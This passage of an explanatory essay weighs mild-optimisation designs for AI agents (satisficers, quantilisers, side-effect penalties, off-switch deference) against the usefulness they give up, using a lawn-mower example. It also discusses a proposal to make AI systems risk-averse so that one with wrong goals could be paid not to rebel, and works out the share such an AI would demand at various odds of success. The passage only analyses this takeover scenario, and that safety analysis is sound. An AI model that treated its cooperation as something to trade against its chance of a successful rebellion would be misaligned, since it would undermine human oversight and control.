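Doing less than the maximum doesn't always make an agent less useful. Heitzig points out that maximising an imperfect measure tends to produce poor results by the standard people care about. In the garden with ten units of water, a maximiser scored on grass alone gives the flowers nothing and leaves the owner with an unlimited loss. A mower that aims to give the grass between four and six units leaves the owner with a value of at least 3.18, out of a possible 3.22. Restraint helps this much only because the owner chose a good range.

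When the measure is nearly right, a restrained agent achieves less of what people want. A satisficer that stops at 100 square metres leaves seven eighths of the garden uncut. A quantiliser gives up the brilliant plans that no person would have thought of, which are much of the reason for wanting a very capable AI. A strong side-effect penalty would stop the mower from stealing a second machine, but it would also stop it from buying a useful one. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that penalising every difference can get in the way of desirable change. An agent with the off-switch design keeps most of its usefulness if it rarely needs to ask a person, but one that handles thousands of decisions an hour can't ask about each of them.

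Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes limiting the loss of usefulness by changing only the agent's attitude to risk. It suggests training AI systems to value each extra unit of resources less than the last, so that they would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. Such an AI could still do ordinary work well, and if it turned out to have the wrong goals, people could pay it a modest amount not to rebel.

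The share of resources an AI would accept instead of rebelling depends on its chance of success. Suppose it values resources by their square root. With a 10% chance of success, it would accept 1% of what it could win by rebelling, since √0.01 is 0.1. It would want 25% if its chance were 50%, and 81% if its chance were 90%. The idea therefore works best with systems that would probably lose, and requires larger offers as they become stronger. It may also make an agent less useful, because some valuable projects require betting large resources on an uncertain result.

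Competition could push developers back towards maximising. Suppose one company sells a mower that quantilises with q at 0.1 and a rival sets q at 0.0001. By the earlier table, the rival's mower cuts 19% more grass. Customers can see that in the first week, but the difference in risk may not show up for years. Turner's thesis describes the same problem at an AI laboratory whose safety experts advise against releasing a new system. Their worries look hypothetical beside the certain gains from releasing it, and if the laboratory does not release it, "the next lab may choose differently."

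There are already small signs of this, such as developers dropping the penalty for straying from a starting model. But competition doesn't always favour the agent that optimises hardest. When optimising against a reward model makes answers visibly worse, developers have a commercial reason to stop, and a mower that kills its owner's tulips will get bad reviews. The pressure is more dangerous when the harm is rare or slow, or falls on somebody else. A faster mower cuts more grass for its owner but may destroy the neighbours' flowers. Unless the law makes the owner or the manufacturer pay for the flowers, neither has much reason to choose a slower machine.
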